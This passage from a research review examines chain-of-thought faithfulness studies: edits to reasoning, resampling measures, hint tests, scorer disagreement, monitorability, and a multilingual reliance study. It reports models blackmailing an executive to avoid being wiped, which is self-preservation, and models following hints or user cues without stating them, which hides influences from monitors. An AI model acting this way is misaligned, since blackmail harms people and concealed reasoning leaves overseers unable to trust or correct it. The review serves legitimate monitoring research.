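The text these models write after an edit suggests that they use their reasoning more than a flip rate would indicate. After the Wikipedia paragraph was inserted, one model wrote that the passage was about slavery and the Civil War, while its problem was about a two-digit number, and then resumed work on the problem. In unedited reasoning, about 15% of sentences express doubt about what came before. This share rose sharply after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. Recovering from the Wikipedia paragraph made the reasoning 53% to 665% longer, depending on the model, not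 counting the paragraph itself.

von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is central to recovery. Their most direct test was to add "Wait" after each edit. When the edit had started an unrelated topic 10% of the way through, this raised the share of robust results on logic problems by 20.5 points. For the other edits at that point, it added only 0.6 to 3.2 points. Doubt evidently helps a model that has gone off topic, but its importance for correcting a false step is less clear.

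Paraphrasing caused the most consistent loss of accuracy. It also halved the share of sentences expressing doubt in the model's later text, to 7.6%, and usually shortened the reasoning. Unlike in the 2023 tests, the wording seems to matter here, because a confident style leads the model to check less. Some content may also have been lost, since GPT-5.1 judged only 92% to 98% of sampled paraphrases equivalent to the originals.

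These open expressions of doubt do not necessarily conflict with the results of Phan and colleagues, whose distilled models almost never corrected the slip in their reasoning. The two studies inserted different errors at different points and measured success differently. Von Recum and colleagues checked only the final answer, so some of the recoveries they recorded may have been silent.

### Text the model could have written

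Most of these edits put text the model didn't write into its reasoning. A model might treat such text differently from its own, which would make its reliance on its usual reasoning look lower than it is.

There is little evidence that models recognise the tampering itself. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, edited half of the chains of thought given to four large open models and asked the models which ones had changed. Even with a warning that edits were possible, accuracy was generally only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing. The models did no better with their own reasoning than with another model's. But a model can resist an edit without suspecting one, as long as it finds that a sentence is wrong or doesn't fit.

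Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, distinguish two kinds of edit. An edit is on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy if not. Sentences written by hand or copied from a different context are usually off-policy. To make an on-policy edit, the researchers cut off the reasoning just before a chosen sentence and let the model continue from there, which they call resampling. They repeat this until the model produces a replacement with the meaning they want. Each complete continuation is called a rollout.

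#### Three measures from resampling

Resampling can also measure how much a sentence matters. Counterfactual importance, which comes from *Thought Anchors* (2025), compares the final answers in two sets of 100 rollouts. One set keeps the sentence and continues after it. The other starts just before it, so the model writes something else. The replacement often says almost the same thing, which would make the sentence look unimportant, so the measure uses only rollouts in which the replacement has a different meaning:

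- importance = D( P′ ‖ P ) = Σ P′(a) × ln( P′(a) / P(a) )

P(a) is the share of rollouts that end in outcome a with the sentence, and P′(a) is the share with a different sentence. The sum runs over all outcomes. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. If a harmful action occurs in 80% of rollouts with the sentence and 60% with a different one, the importance is 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.8) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.2), or about 0.10.

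A reasoning model may express the deleted idea again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore add a stricter measure, counterfactual++ importance, which uses only rollouts where the idea never reappears. They also measure resilience, or how hard an idea is to remove. They resample from the original sentence and look for a close match in the new text. If they find one, they resample from there, and they repeat this until the idea no longer appears. An idea that returns twice before disappearing has a resilience of 2.

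The researchers applied these measures to a scenario in which a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive plans to wipe it at 5 pm and is having an affair. They used four reasoning models: a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, Llama Nemotron Ultra and DeepSeek-R1-0528. For each model, they took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail and ran 100 rollouts per sentence.

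Sentences such as "My primary goal is survival" had the lowest resilience, between about 1 and 4. Their counterfactual++ importance was also tiny (0.001 to 0.003). A value of 0.002 corresponds to a fall in the blackmail rate from 80% to about 77.5%. Sentences that laid out a plan had much more influence. Macar and colleagues infer that the statements about survival are mostly rationalisations, but add that this doesn't settle whether a drive for self-preservation is at work in the models.

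#### Inserted and resampled sentences compared

Macar and colleagues then tested whether sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern or an alternative plan could prevent blackmail, and ran the same test on whistleblowing. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from another model, or taken from the same model's reasoning in another context, and their effects on the final decision clustered near zero. Resampled sentences with the same general meanings had much larger effects. For some targets they reduced the behaviour by 100%, though this was the best of many results and shouldn't be read as typical.

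The model receives only text, so a typed sentence and an identical sampled one must have the same effect. The advantage of resampling must therefore come from the sentences it supplies. In one example, the model speculates that someone else has the executive's passcode, and the resampled sentence is "However, that's speculative." The handwritten equivalent is "Actually, I'm not sure about this", which would fit almost anywhere. Resampled sentences may work better because they are more specific, and not just because they are more probable. Macar and colleagues also had an agent choose sentences using the model's token probabilities, and these still had less effect than resampled ones.

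They also classified what the model did immediately after each insertion. These are the percentages for the blackmail scenario and for MATH, a set of competition problems. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the inserted sentence but continued as before.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail, no effect | Blackmail, plan changed | MATH, no effect | MATH, plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
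| Handwritten | 24.5 | 64.7 | 9.2 | 64.7 |
| Another model | 26.1 | 64.2 | 24.2 | 49.9 |
| Same model, other context | 27.6 | 62.0 | 22.5 | 48.6 |
| Resampled | 11.4 | 67.4 | 32.3 | 55.1 |

In the blackmail scenario, off-policy sentences changed the immediate plan almost as often as resampled ones did. So the model usually responded to them, but the response seldom lasted until the decision. On MATH, resampled sentences were the most likely to have no immediate effect, and handwritten ones were the least likely. There is therefore good evidence that off-policy edits understate the influence of reasoning in these decision scenarios, but it doesn't automatically extend to mathematics.

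On-policy edits also can't fully replace planted mistakes. If a model would almost never write 3 + 4 = 6, there is no on-policy version of that error to sample. Some real situations also involve text the model didn't write. Jia and Mu point to faulty tool outputs and reasoning passed on by another model, where an off-policy edit is the right test.

### Moving reasoning written under a hint

Macar and colleagues also used resampling to study how a hint can influence an answer without appearing in the reasoning. They gave MMLU questions to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, with and without a line saying that a professor favoured a particular wrong option. They kept 40 questions on which the hint made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose that option. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

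They then copied this reasoning into a prompt without the hint, first one sentence, then the first two, and so on to the end. For each length, they had the model continue from there 100 times and counted how often it gave the hinted answer.

The hinted answer became more common as the transplanted text grew longer, usually without a sudden jump at any one sentence. Since the new prompt contained no hint, the increase must have come from the reasoning itself. The hint's influence was spread over many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in reasoning written with a hint. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning and argue that a monitor may be unable to find any single sentence that is a lie.

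This is strong evidence that the answer relied on the text, and it extends the result of Zaman and Srivastava, who transplanted whole explanations. It is weaker evidence that the model reached the answer by reasoning. If the model had chosen the hinted option at once and then written a justification for it, each sentence would still make a model without the hint more likely to choose that option, and the curve would rise just as gradually. A researcher could test for this by cutting the reasoning at the same points with the hint still in the prompt. If the model already gave the hinted answer with all the reasoning removed, the reasoning would be post-hoc, even if it led a model without the hint to the same answer.

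*Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, a blog post by intentionallydense, repeated the experiment with two smaller models. It also found that 47 problems in the original data came from only 38 distinct questions. On the 28 distinct questions shared by both studies, the original model gave the hinted answer 30% of the time with no transplanted text and 99% of the time with all of it. The last part of this rise is not very informative, because by then the transplanted text usually includes the conclusion.

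The follow-up added a useful control, which was to transplant correct reasoning written without a hint. These are the shares of answers that matched the transplanted reasoning, in percent:

| Model | Transplanted reasoning | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | hinted | 30 | 93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | correct | 33 | 91 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | hinted | 30 | 77 |
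| Qwen3-1.7B | correct | 36 | 84 |

Both models followed good and bad reasoning to a similar extent, so this kind of rise doesn't indicate hidden bias in the text. When Qwen3-1.7B resisted, it was mostly sticking to the answer it already favored. On seven questions, it followed the correct reasoning but resisted the hinted reasoning, and on six it did the reverse.

### The costs of resampling

Resampling takes a lot of compute. At 100 rollouts per sentence, a chain of 80 sentences needs 8,000 continuations, and 20 such chains need 160,000 for a single model. Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring.

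They also studied hiring bias in Qwen3-8B, using a design that needed less compute. The model decided whether to interview candidates whose CVs were identical except for names suggesting different genders and ethnicities. The researchers generated 500 chains for each version of eight CVs, resampled only once from each sentence, and averaged the effects over groups of similar sentences. Comparing Black women's names with white men's, they estimated that the kinds of sentence in the reasoning accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision, although the reasoning almost never mentions such biases. This percentage comes from a regression on the original chains, so it is weaker causal evidence than the resampling, and the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight CVs.

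The measures also depend on a rule for deciding when two sentences mean the same thing. Macar and colleagues convert each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compare the lists, and use the median similarity as the threshold. If a researcher calculates the median separately for each sentence, half the replacements will count as different even when they all say nearly the same thing, because a median always puts half the comparisons on each side. Repeating the analysis with several thresholds would show how much the choice affects the results.

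Another problem with the stricter measure is that it selects rollouts by what happens later in them. Suppose a model resorts to blackmail in 82 of 100 rollouts, whether or not we delete a sentence that states the plan. In 80 of the rollouts without the sentence, the plan reappears and the model carries it out. In the other 20, the plan never reappears, and two end in blackmail. Ordinary importance, which is calculated before filtering out similar replacements, is 0. If we keep only the 20 rollouts where the plan never reappears, we compare a blackmail rate of 10% with one of 82%, and the importance is about 1.24. Much of that difference arises because we selected rollouts in which the model had chosen to do something else.

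Macar and colleagues reduce this problem by resampling from the point where the idea returns instead of discarding the rollout. But if the idea still returns when they reach their limit on attempts, that rollout can't contribute to the measure. The bias should be greatest for sentences that nearly state the outcome, such as a plan to send a threatening email. This selection may therefore partly explain the high importance of planning sentences, but it less easily explains the low importance of statements about survival.

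## Hints in the prompt, and three ways of scoring the same answers

Researchers use hint tests to look for causes of an answer that the reasoning text leaves out, which editing that text can't reveal. They edit the prompt to add a cue that favours one answer, check whether the model's answer changes to that one, and then read the reasoning to see whether it acknowledges the cue.

### From a changed answer to a percentage

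The model answers a question once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a different option, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor favours A. Only the cases where the answer moves to the hinted option count:

- acknowledgement rate = switches to the hinted answer in which the reasoning credits the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

If a hint changes 40 answers and the reasoning attributes 10 of them to the hint, the result is 25%, which most studies call a faithfulness rate.

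Turpin and colleagues introduced the design in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added biasing features to prompts and found that models rarely mentioned them, even when the features changed the answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using six kinds of hint on MMLU and GPQA questions. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%.

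An unacknowledged switch shows only that the answer differed when the hint was present and that the written reasoning didn't mention the hint. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) separates this from the stronger claim, still an inference, that the model picked the answer before it wrote the reasoning.

A switch isn't always due to the hint, either. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a blog post about a 2026 rerun of the Anthropic test on thirty models, looked at hints that pointed to the correct answer on questions the model had got wrong. On about 41% of these questions, the model was right at least once in five attempts without a hint. Some switches to the correct answer would therefore have happened anyway, and in those cases there was no influence from the hint for the model to acknowledge. Anthropic's scoring corrects for chance switches but assumes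 they are spread evenly over the options. Hints that point to wrong answers, which most studies use, largely avoid the problem.

All thirty models in the rerun still followed some wrong hints. This corrects some of Anthropic's reports on its newer models, which said that hint tests no longer work because the models hardly use the hints. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely acknowledged it, though the researchers could read only summaries of their reasoning.

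### One set of traces, three scorers

Someone, or something, has to decide whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, tested how much this decision affects the result. The data came from 12 open-weight reasoning models, which answered 498 MMLU and GPQA questions with five kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong option. In 10,276 of the 29,880 runs with a hint, the answer moved to the hinted option. Young scored the reasoning from these runs (the traces) in three ways:

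- a detector with 38 word patterns, such as "the professor suggested"
- a two-stage pipeline, which accepts any trace that matches a pattern and sends the rest to three language models for a majority vote
- Claude Sonnet 4 as a single judge, which had to decide whether the hint was a reason for the answer

The overall acknowledgement rates were 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. The differences were much larger for some hints than for others (rates in percent):

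| Hint | Traces | Word patterns | Pipeline | Sonnet 4 | Agreement (κ), pipeline and Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 96.8 | 97.3 | 53.9 | 0.06 |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 67.9 | 68.6 | 35.5 | 0.11 |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 59.8 | 60.4 | 69.9 | 0.36 |
| The answer the grading system expects | 2,829 | 79.8 | 80.6 | 77.7 | 0.42 |
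| An answer from unauthorised access | 3,232 | 87.7 | 88.4 | 79.4 | 0.35 |

The last column is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. On the professor hint, the pipeline and Sonnet 4 gave the same verdict on 56.5% of traces. But two unrelated scorers that accepted 97.3% and 53.9% of traces would agree on 53.7% anyway:

- κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06

The word-pattern figures are inconsistent. Weighted by the number of traces, the rates by hint average about 82%, but the rates by model average the published 74.4%. The vote by three models may therefore have added either 8 points to the detector's rate or less than 1. This inconsistency doesn't affect the comparison between the pipeline and Sonnet 4.

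The choice of scorer also changes which models look best. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 under the pipeline, at 98.9%, but seventh under Sonnet 4, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B, from the research institute AI2, went from ninth to third. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.90, so they agree to some extent, but 12 models are too few to tell how closely.

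### A mention or an admission of dependence

On the professor hint, the pipeline accepted 883 traces that Sonnet 4 rejected, while Sonnet 4 accepted only two that the pipeline rejected. In a typical case given by Young, the model writes that the professor suggested B, then says that it also arrives at B after analysing the chemistry. The word patterns count this as an acknowledgement because it mentions the professor, but Sonnet 4 rejects it because the text presents the professor's opinion as incidental.

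Young considers both readings defensible, and the better one depends on the purpose. The model had chosen a different option before it saw the hint, so its claim to have reached B independently is doubtful. A study of whether the text correctly describes the hint's role should reject this trace. Someone monitoring the model for outside influence may need only the mention, because it can prompt a closer look.

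The pipeline mixes the two standards. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the study that produced the traces, gave its three voting models the same instruction as Sonnet 4, to accept a trace only if the reasoning depended on the hint. But the voting models received only the traces that matched no pattern. If a trace named the professor, the pipeline accepted it without checking for dependence, which explains the 883 cases.

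Different standards don't explain every disagreement. Across the five hints, Sonnet 4 accepted 722 traces that the pipeline rejected, about a quarter of all their disagreements. In these cases, Sonnet 4 and the voting models were asked the same question, and Sonnet 4 answered yes while the voting models answered no. Some of these disagreements may come from missing text, since Young cut the reasoning to 4,000 characters for the vote. The rest are ordinary disagreements between judges, and Young has no human labels to show which were right.

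A scorer that only reads the text cannot establish that the answer depended on the hint. Jia and colleagues tested for this dependence on maths problems with a numerical hint. They changed the number either in the prompt or where the reasoning repeated it, and compared the effects on the answer. After training meant to make information pass through the reasoning, changing the number there affected the answer more than it had before. The same kind of edit could show whether a mention of the professor affects the answer.

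### DeepSeek-R1 at 39%, 75% and 95%

Young's traces from DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% under the pipeline and 74.8% under Sonnet 4, compared with Anthropic's 39%. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader standard for what counts as acknowledgement could explain the difference. For example, the hint about unauthorised access included an explicit instruction to use the information.

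The 2026 rerun is better evidence that the judge matters, because two judges scored the same transcripts. Claude Opus 4.8 rated R1's reasoning as far more faithful than Anthropic had reported, while the older Claude 3 Opus gave a rate close to the original. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* also found that R1 followed wrong hints much less often than in the original study, and couldn't explain why. The published rates may therefore differ in which cases they cover as well as in how those cases were judged.

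The result also depends on which text the judge reads. Using keywords, Young found a reference to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces but 28.6% of their final replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this as suppression, but a final reply often gives only a short case for the chosen option, so omitting the hint there is weaker evidence of concealment than omitting it from the reasoning.

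### Model size and acknowledgement

*Lie to Me* found almost no relationship between model size and acknowledgement. A straight-line fit of Sonnet 4's rates against the logarithm of each model's active parameters (those used for each token) had an R² of 0.07. GPT-OSS-120B, with 5.1 billion active parameters, scored 84.9%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with 37 billion, scored 89.9%. Two models with 32 billion scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

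An R² of 0.07 across 12 models is weak evidence that size makes no difference. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.26, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.37 to 0.73. The models also differ in their training, which Young thinks matters more than size. The result doesn't contradict the inverse scaling that Lanham and colleagues found, because they measured how often reasoning changed the answer, which doesn't determine whether the reasoning mentions a hint.

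### Unfaithful or incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava think reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. They add that the hint test can lead to the opposite error, where reasoning counts as faithful because it mentions a hint, even if the hint didn't drive the decision.

They used three hints: a professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, and black squares that marked the correct options in worked examples and the hinted option in the question. On every task, about 80% or more of the switches by their three small models went unacknowledged. They then gave the unacknowledged chains two other tests. In the filler test, they replaced the whole chain with a single "..." and counted the chain as faithful if the answer changed. In the unlearning test, devised by Tutek and colleagues, a chain counted as faithful if erasing any one step from the model's weights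 changed the prediction.

Adding up their published counts over all tasks and hints gives these totals:

| Model | Unacknowledged chains | Usable in filler test | Passed | Usable in unlearning test | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4,570 | 4,570 | 24% | 3,155 | 26% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 745 | 745 | 41% | 400 | 76% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2,503 | 273 | 48% | 122 | 77% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 593 | 587 | 26% | not tested | |
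| Llama-3.3-70B | 890 | 890 | 4% | not tested | |

The paper's main claim, that other tests pass more than half of the unacknowledged chains for some models, therefore depends on the unlearning test. For Llama-3-8B, that test covered only 5% of the chains, largely because the model often wrote nothing usable after a hint. The low figure for Llama-3.3-70B comes mostly from the metadata hint, which supplied 659 of its chains. Only one of those 659 passed.

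The choice of judge matters here too. On 100 chains that Zaman and Srivastava labelled by hand, their judge had 36% precision, 31% recall and 80% accuracy. These figures imply that 16 chains acknowledged the hint, and that the judge found 5 of them and wrongly accepted 9 others. Its overall rate of 14% was therefore close to the 16% from the hand labels, even though it often picked the wrong chains. They repeated both tests on chains that contained no hint words, and the pattern held.

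#### What passes through the reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through reasoning that doesn't mention it. If p is the probability of the hinted answer:

- direct effect = p(question with hint, original reasoning) − p(question alone, original reasoning)
- indirect effect = p(question alone, reasoning written under the hint) − p(question alone, original reasoning)

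Suppose p is 0.10 at first, 0.45 when we add only the hint, and 0.40 when we swap only the reasoning. The direct effect is then 0.35 and the indirect effect is 0.30.

The professor hint's indirect effect, which appeared in all three small models, was often about as large as its direct effect. The metadata hint worked mostly directly, while the black squares worked mostly through the reasoning. The researchers suggest that a plainly stated answer encourages the model to justify it afterwards, while a subtler cue shapes the reasoning itself. Qwen-3-32B was an exception, because its reasoning made the hinted answer less probable with the metadata hint.

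These results are good evidence that such reasoning sometimes affects the answer, and they agree with the transplant experiment by Macar and colleagues. Neither shows that the reasoning accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

#### Sampling until the hint appears

If the reasoning omits the hint only because it is a summary, another sample might include it. Zaman and Srivastava therefore drew 128 samples per question and calculated faithful@k, the chance that at least one of k samples acknowledges the hint. If n samples switch to the hinted answer and c of them acknowledge it:

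- faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. With n = 64 and c = 4, faithful@1 is 6% and faithful@16 is 69%.

With the professor hint, Gemma-3-4B reached almost 90% at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 50%. With the metadata and black-square hints, the small models' scores barely rose. The formula guarantees that the score can't fall as k grows and must rise at some point unless c is 0 or n, so the steady rise with the professor hint is not in itself a sign of incompleteness, though Zaman and Srivastava take it as one. They also argue that the different curves for different hints rule out occasional, random acknowledgement, but the curves could differ because the rate of acknowledgement varies by hint. A model that acknowledged a hint in 13% of samples would reach about 90% in 16 attempts, and one that did so in 0.1%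 would reach less than 2%.

The experiment also doesn't support the paper's suggestion that tight token limits cause much of the apparent unfaithfulness, because it allowed more samples, not longer ones. It does show that some models can name the hint as an influence even when they usually don't. But a person who reads only one chain of thought is no more likely to see the hint acknowledged than before.

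#### Why the omission still matters

Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't make the rest of the text false. But in most of the cases that the test keeps, the hint changed the answer, and it is the cause the researcher can be surest of. A reader who sees only the other reasons would wrongly expect the model to give the same answer without the hint. Passing the filler test doesn't remove this problem, since the triangle example described earlier would also pass.

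Some of the text is wrong as well as incomplete. In Zaman and Srivastava's own examples, reasoning written under a hint sometimes states false facts, and in one case it reinterprets an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay clear. Models also produce doubtful justifications without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) asked models separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, and the models sometimes argued coherently for yes both times. Honest mistakes could produce such a pair, but so could a general preference for yes, which neither argument mentions.

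The two sides disagree less than their terms suggest. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all reasoning text is faithful, and they accept the hint test as a useful measure of reporting. Jia and colleagues call an unmentioned hint a completeness failure. When they used reinforcement learning to train a model on problems with a usually reliable hint, the model increasingly followed the hint even when the hint was wrong, but still rarely mentioned it. Whatever we call this omission, someone reading the reasoning would usually have missed the model's use of the hint.

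### Hints that take work to use

A model can copy a professor's answer without written reasoning, so it doesn't need to mention the professor. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, tests whether this changes when the hint takes work to use. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B maths problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts. The problems had whole-number answers and weren't multiple choice, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the hint.

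The 131 hints ranged from plain answers to small puzzles. One hint gave the answer, 4056, as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4002. METR estimated how often each model could work out a hint without reasoning, and classed a hint as requiring reasoning if the figure was 1% or less. The figure was 99% or more for all of the professor, metadata and grading-code hints that METR copied from Anthropic.

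METR used two standards. The strict one requires the reasoning to acknowledge the hint, and the relaxed one also accepts reasoning that shows every major step from the hint to the answer. For example, if the hint is "7 + 8 × 2", reasoning that works out the sum but claims the expression came from a dream fails the strict standard and passes the relaxed one. Models often failed the strict standard even on complex hints, but in 21,272 runs where the hint required reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed one.

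METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the problem, the reasoning and the answer, without the original prompt, and decide whether the model had used a hint. o3 detected 99.3% of the cases of hint use, including about 99% for the easiest hints, and correctly classified 96.2% of the runs without a hint. The runs with hints used problems the model couldn't solve, while the runs without hints used problems it could, so o3 may have detected hints partly from signs of difficulty in the reasoning. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models use the hints more reliably, and acknowledges that this prompt may have made them mention the hints more often.

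*LLM CoTs remain monitorable*, a replication by Dhoot, found a similar result in 11 models from six families. The models followed simple hints without acknowledging them at well above the baseline rate, but did so at only about the baseline rate when the hints required computation. The low acknowledgement rates in most hint tests are therefore poor evidence that a model could hide a long calculation. They are better evidence about influences that need no calculation, such as deference to a user.

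### Where the cue arrives and how plainly it speaks

In most hint tests, the hint is in the user's message. An AI agent may instead learn its user's preferences from an email or browsing history that it retrieves with a tool. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies ...*, compared these situations in 15 open-weight models. The hint suggested, for example, that the user was liberal or conservative. It was either a plain summary or raw material from which the model had to infer the preference, and each version was tested with the same wording in the user's message and in a tool's output.

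Their standard is stricter than a mention, because the reasoning has to state the decision to tailor the answer to the preference. They report two rates:

- verbalised commitment = answers that follow the cue and state the decision ÷ answers that follow the cue
- unverbalised adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − verbalised commitment)

Every model stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool, and also when it had to infer the preference. Verbalised commitment fell from user messages to tool outputs by between 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) and 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B). Unverbalised adoption was 3 to 21 points higher for tool outputs in all 15 models. OLMo's problem is smaller than its 77-point drop suggests, because it seldom followed cues from tools.

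Gema and colleagues repeated the scoring with a second judge from another developer. The second judge scored verbalised commitment higher for every model and changed some of the rankings, but the main patterns remained. Comparisons within each model are therefore more dependable than the rates. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap in unverbalised adoption between user messages and tool outputs for seven models and widened it for four. For some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because unverbalised adoption rose for user messages.

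Some answers may match the cue by coincidence. The study includes only answers that take a stance, and each scenario has cues for both sides, so a model that always took the same side would match the cue half the time. Across all the models, 43% to 58% of answers followed the cue, depending on the condition. The researchers reduced this problem by requiring the model to be uncommitted when it saw no cue. But if cues from tools have less influence, more of those matches could be accidental, and the model would have made no decision to follow the cue that it could mention in its reasoning.

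Monitoring was much harder here than in METR's study. GPT-5.6-Luna read the transcripts and scored how far each answer was tailored to the user. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was only 0.71 to 0.73 (guessing gives 0.5). Access to the reasoning raised this by 0.01 to 0.02 for cues in the user's message and did not clearly help with cues from tools. Tailoring an opinion to a reader may take little or no written reasoning, whereas the models had to write down their calculations to use METR's harder hints.

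## The same questions in eight languages (2026)

The studies described so far usually differ in their models, questions, edits and scoring all at once, so their numbers are hard to compare. In October 2026, Resck and colleagues held most of these fixed and varied the language. They expected factual recall to be weaker in languages with less training text, so that models would rely more on written reasoning when a question calls for a fact they can't recall. They call this the Reliance Hypothesis. It predicts little difference between languages on questions that have to be worked out, because a model should need its reasoning for those in any language.

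### The design

The study used 1,347 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, in English and in professional translations into seven other languages. Four of the eight subjects mainly test knowledge (clinical knowledge, professional medicine, world religions and global facts). The other four mainly test reasoning (formal logic and three kinds of mathematics). The study tested four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters: Gemma-3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-Expanse-8B.

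The four edits have the same names as the 2023 tests but differ in detail. Early answering keeps only the first third of the reasoning, and the filler-token edit replaces every character with a dot. For adding mistakes, a larger Qwen model swaps one word for its antonym. For paraphrasing, the larger model rewords the first three quarters of the reasoning and the tested model writes the rest. Resck and colleagues scored every edit by answer flips, probability drops and log-probability drops.

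The study estimated how much text the models had seen in each language by counting that language's tokens in CulturaX, a large collection of web text. A language's resource level is the base-10 logarithm of that count, so one unit is a tenfold difference in tokens. An output is usable if it contains both some reasoning and an answer in the requested format.

| Language | Resource level | Usable outputs (%) | Accuracy of usable outputs (%) | Answers with a starting probability above 0.99 (%) |
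|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12.45 | 97 | 67 | 93 |
| Spanish | 11.57 | 97 | 60 | 91 |
| Chinese | 11.36 | 96 | 59 | 91 |
| Japanese | 11.03 | 94 | 49 | 86 |
| Arabic | 10.84 | 92 | 50 | 89 |
| Bengali | 9.98 | 77 | 44 | 88 |
| Swahili | 7.49 | 60 | 42 | 75 |
| Yoruba | 4.63 | 35 | 31 | 63 |

CulturaX has about 2.8 trillion tokens of English and about 43,000 of Yoruba, fewer than a typical novel. The models must have been trained on more Yoruba than that to write it at all, so the scale probably exaggerates the distance between Yoruba and the other languages.

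### Why the sample is eight languages

The models made about 43,000 attempts at questions, but in only eight languages, so there are only eight values of resource level to compare. If something else about Yoruba, such as how the tokenizer splits its words, makes models rely on their reasoning, asking thousands more Yoruba questions would give a more precise estimate of the effect but wouldn't show that scarce training text causes it.

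Translated questions also overlap in what they test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, analysed a benchmark of 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. Allowing for the overlap made the standard error 1.88 times larger, so the 2,500 questions gave only about as much precision as 700 independent ones.

Resck and colleagues first averaged the scores for each combination of model, subject and language, then fitted this regression:

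- average reliance = model effect + subject effect + β × resource level + error

The model effect accounts for some models reacting more to edits in every language, and the subject effect does the same for subjects. The slope β is the change in reliance for each tenfold increase in text, so a negative β means models rely more on their reasoning in languages with less text. The researchers estimated separate values of β for knowledge subjects and reasoning subjects.

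To test a slope, they reassigned the eight resource levels to the languages in all 8! = 40,320 possible orders and recalculated the slope each time. The p-value is the share of orders that give a slope at least as extreme as the real one. Simonsohn (2021) explains the idea in *Hyping Fisher* with the example of an experiment that puts shoppers in a happy or sad mood. If shuffling the "happy" and "sad" labels often produces as large a difference in spending as the real labels do, the real difference could easily be due to chance.

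Training text was not assigned to languages at random, so a small p-value here shows only that reliance and resource level are more strongly correlated than chance would usually produce. The comparison between knowledge and reasoning questions is stronger evidence because it cancels out any property of a language that affects both kinds of question equally.

A few extreme values can still dominate a slope. One measure of this is leverage, the share of the variation in the explanatory variable that comes from one observation or group. *Channelling Fisher* (Young, 2018) found that the largest share averaged 5.8% in 53 economics papers. Yoruba's share, calculated from the resource levels above, is about 59%.

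The shuffling test gives some protection against this. If Yoruba had a higher reliance and the other seven languages were all equal, one shuffle in eight would leave Yoruba with its own resource level. The p-value would then be 12.5%, above the usual 5% threshold for significance. But if Yoruba and Swahili were equally high and the other six were equally low, the p-value would be 1/28, or 3.6%, so two languages could produce a significant result by themselves.

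### Slopes by edit

These are the slopes for the log-probability drop:

| Edit | Knowledge | Reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | −0.08 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| Filler tokens | −0.15 | 0.08 | −0.23 |
| Adding mistakes | −0.16 | 0.01 | −0.17 |
| Paraphrasing | −0.22 | −0.03 | −0.19 |

On knowledge questions, reliance rises significantly as the amount of text in a language falls, for every edit except early answering. English and Yoruba are 7.8 units apart, so the slope for mistakes predicts a log-probability drop about 1.3 larger in Yoruba, and the observed gap was 1.2. On reasoning questions, the only significant slope is the positive one for early answering. The difference between the two kinds of question is significant for every edit except paraphrasing.

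Comparing individual answers supports the same conclusion. Among knowledge questions with usable outputs in both languages, a planted mistake changed the answer only in Yoruba 80 times and only in English 9 times. On reasoning questions, the counts were 73 and 40, a much smaller imbalance.

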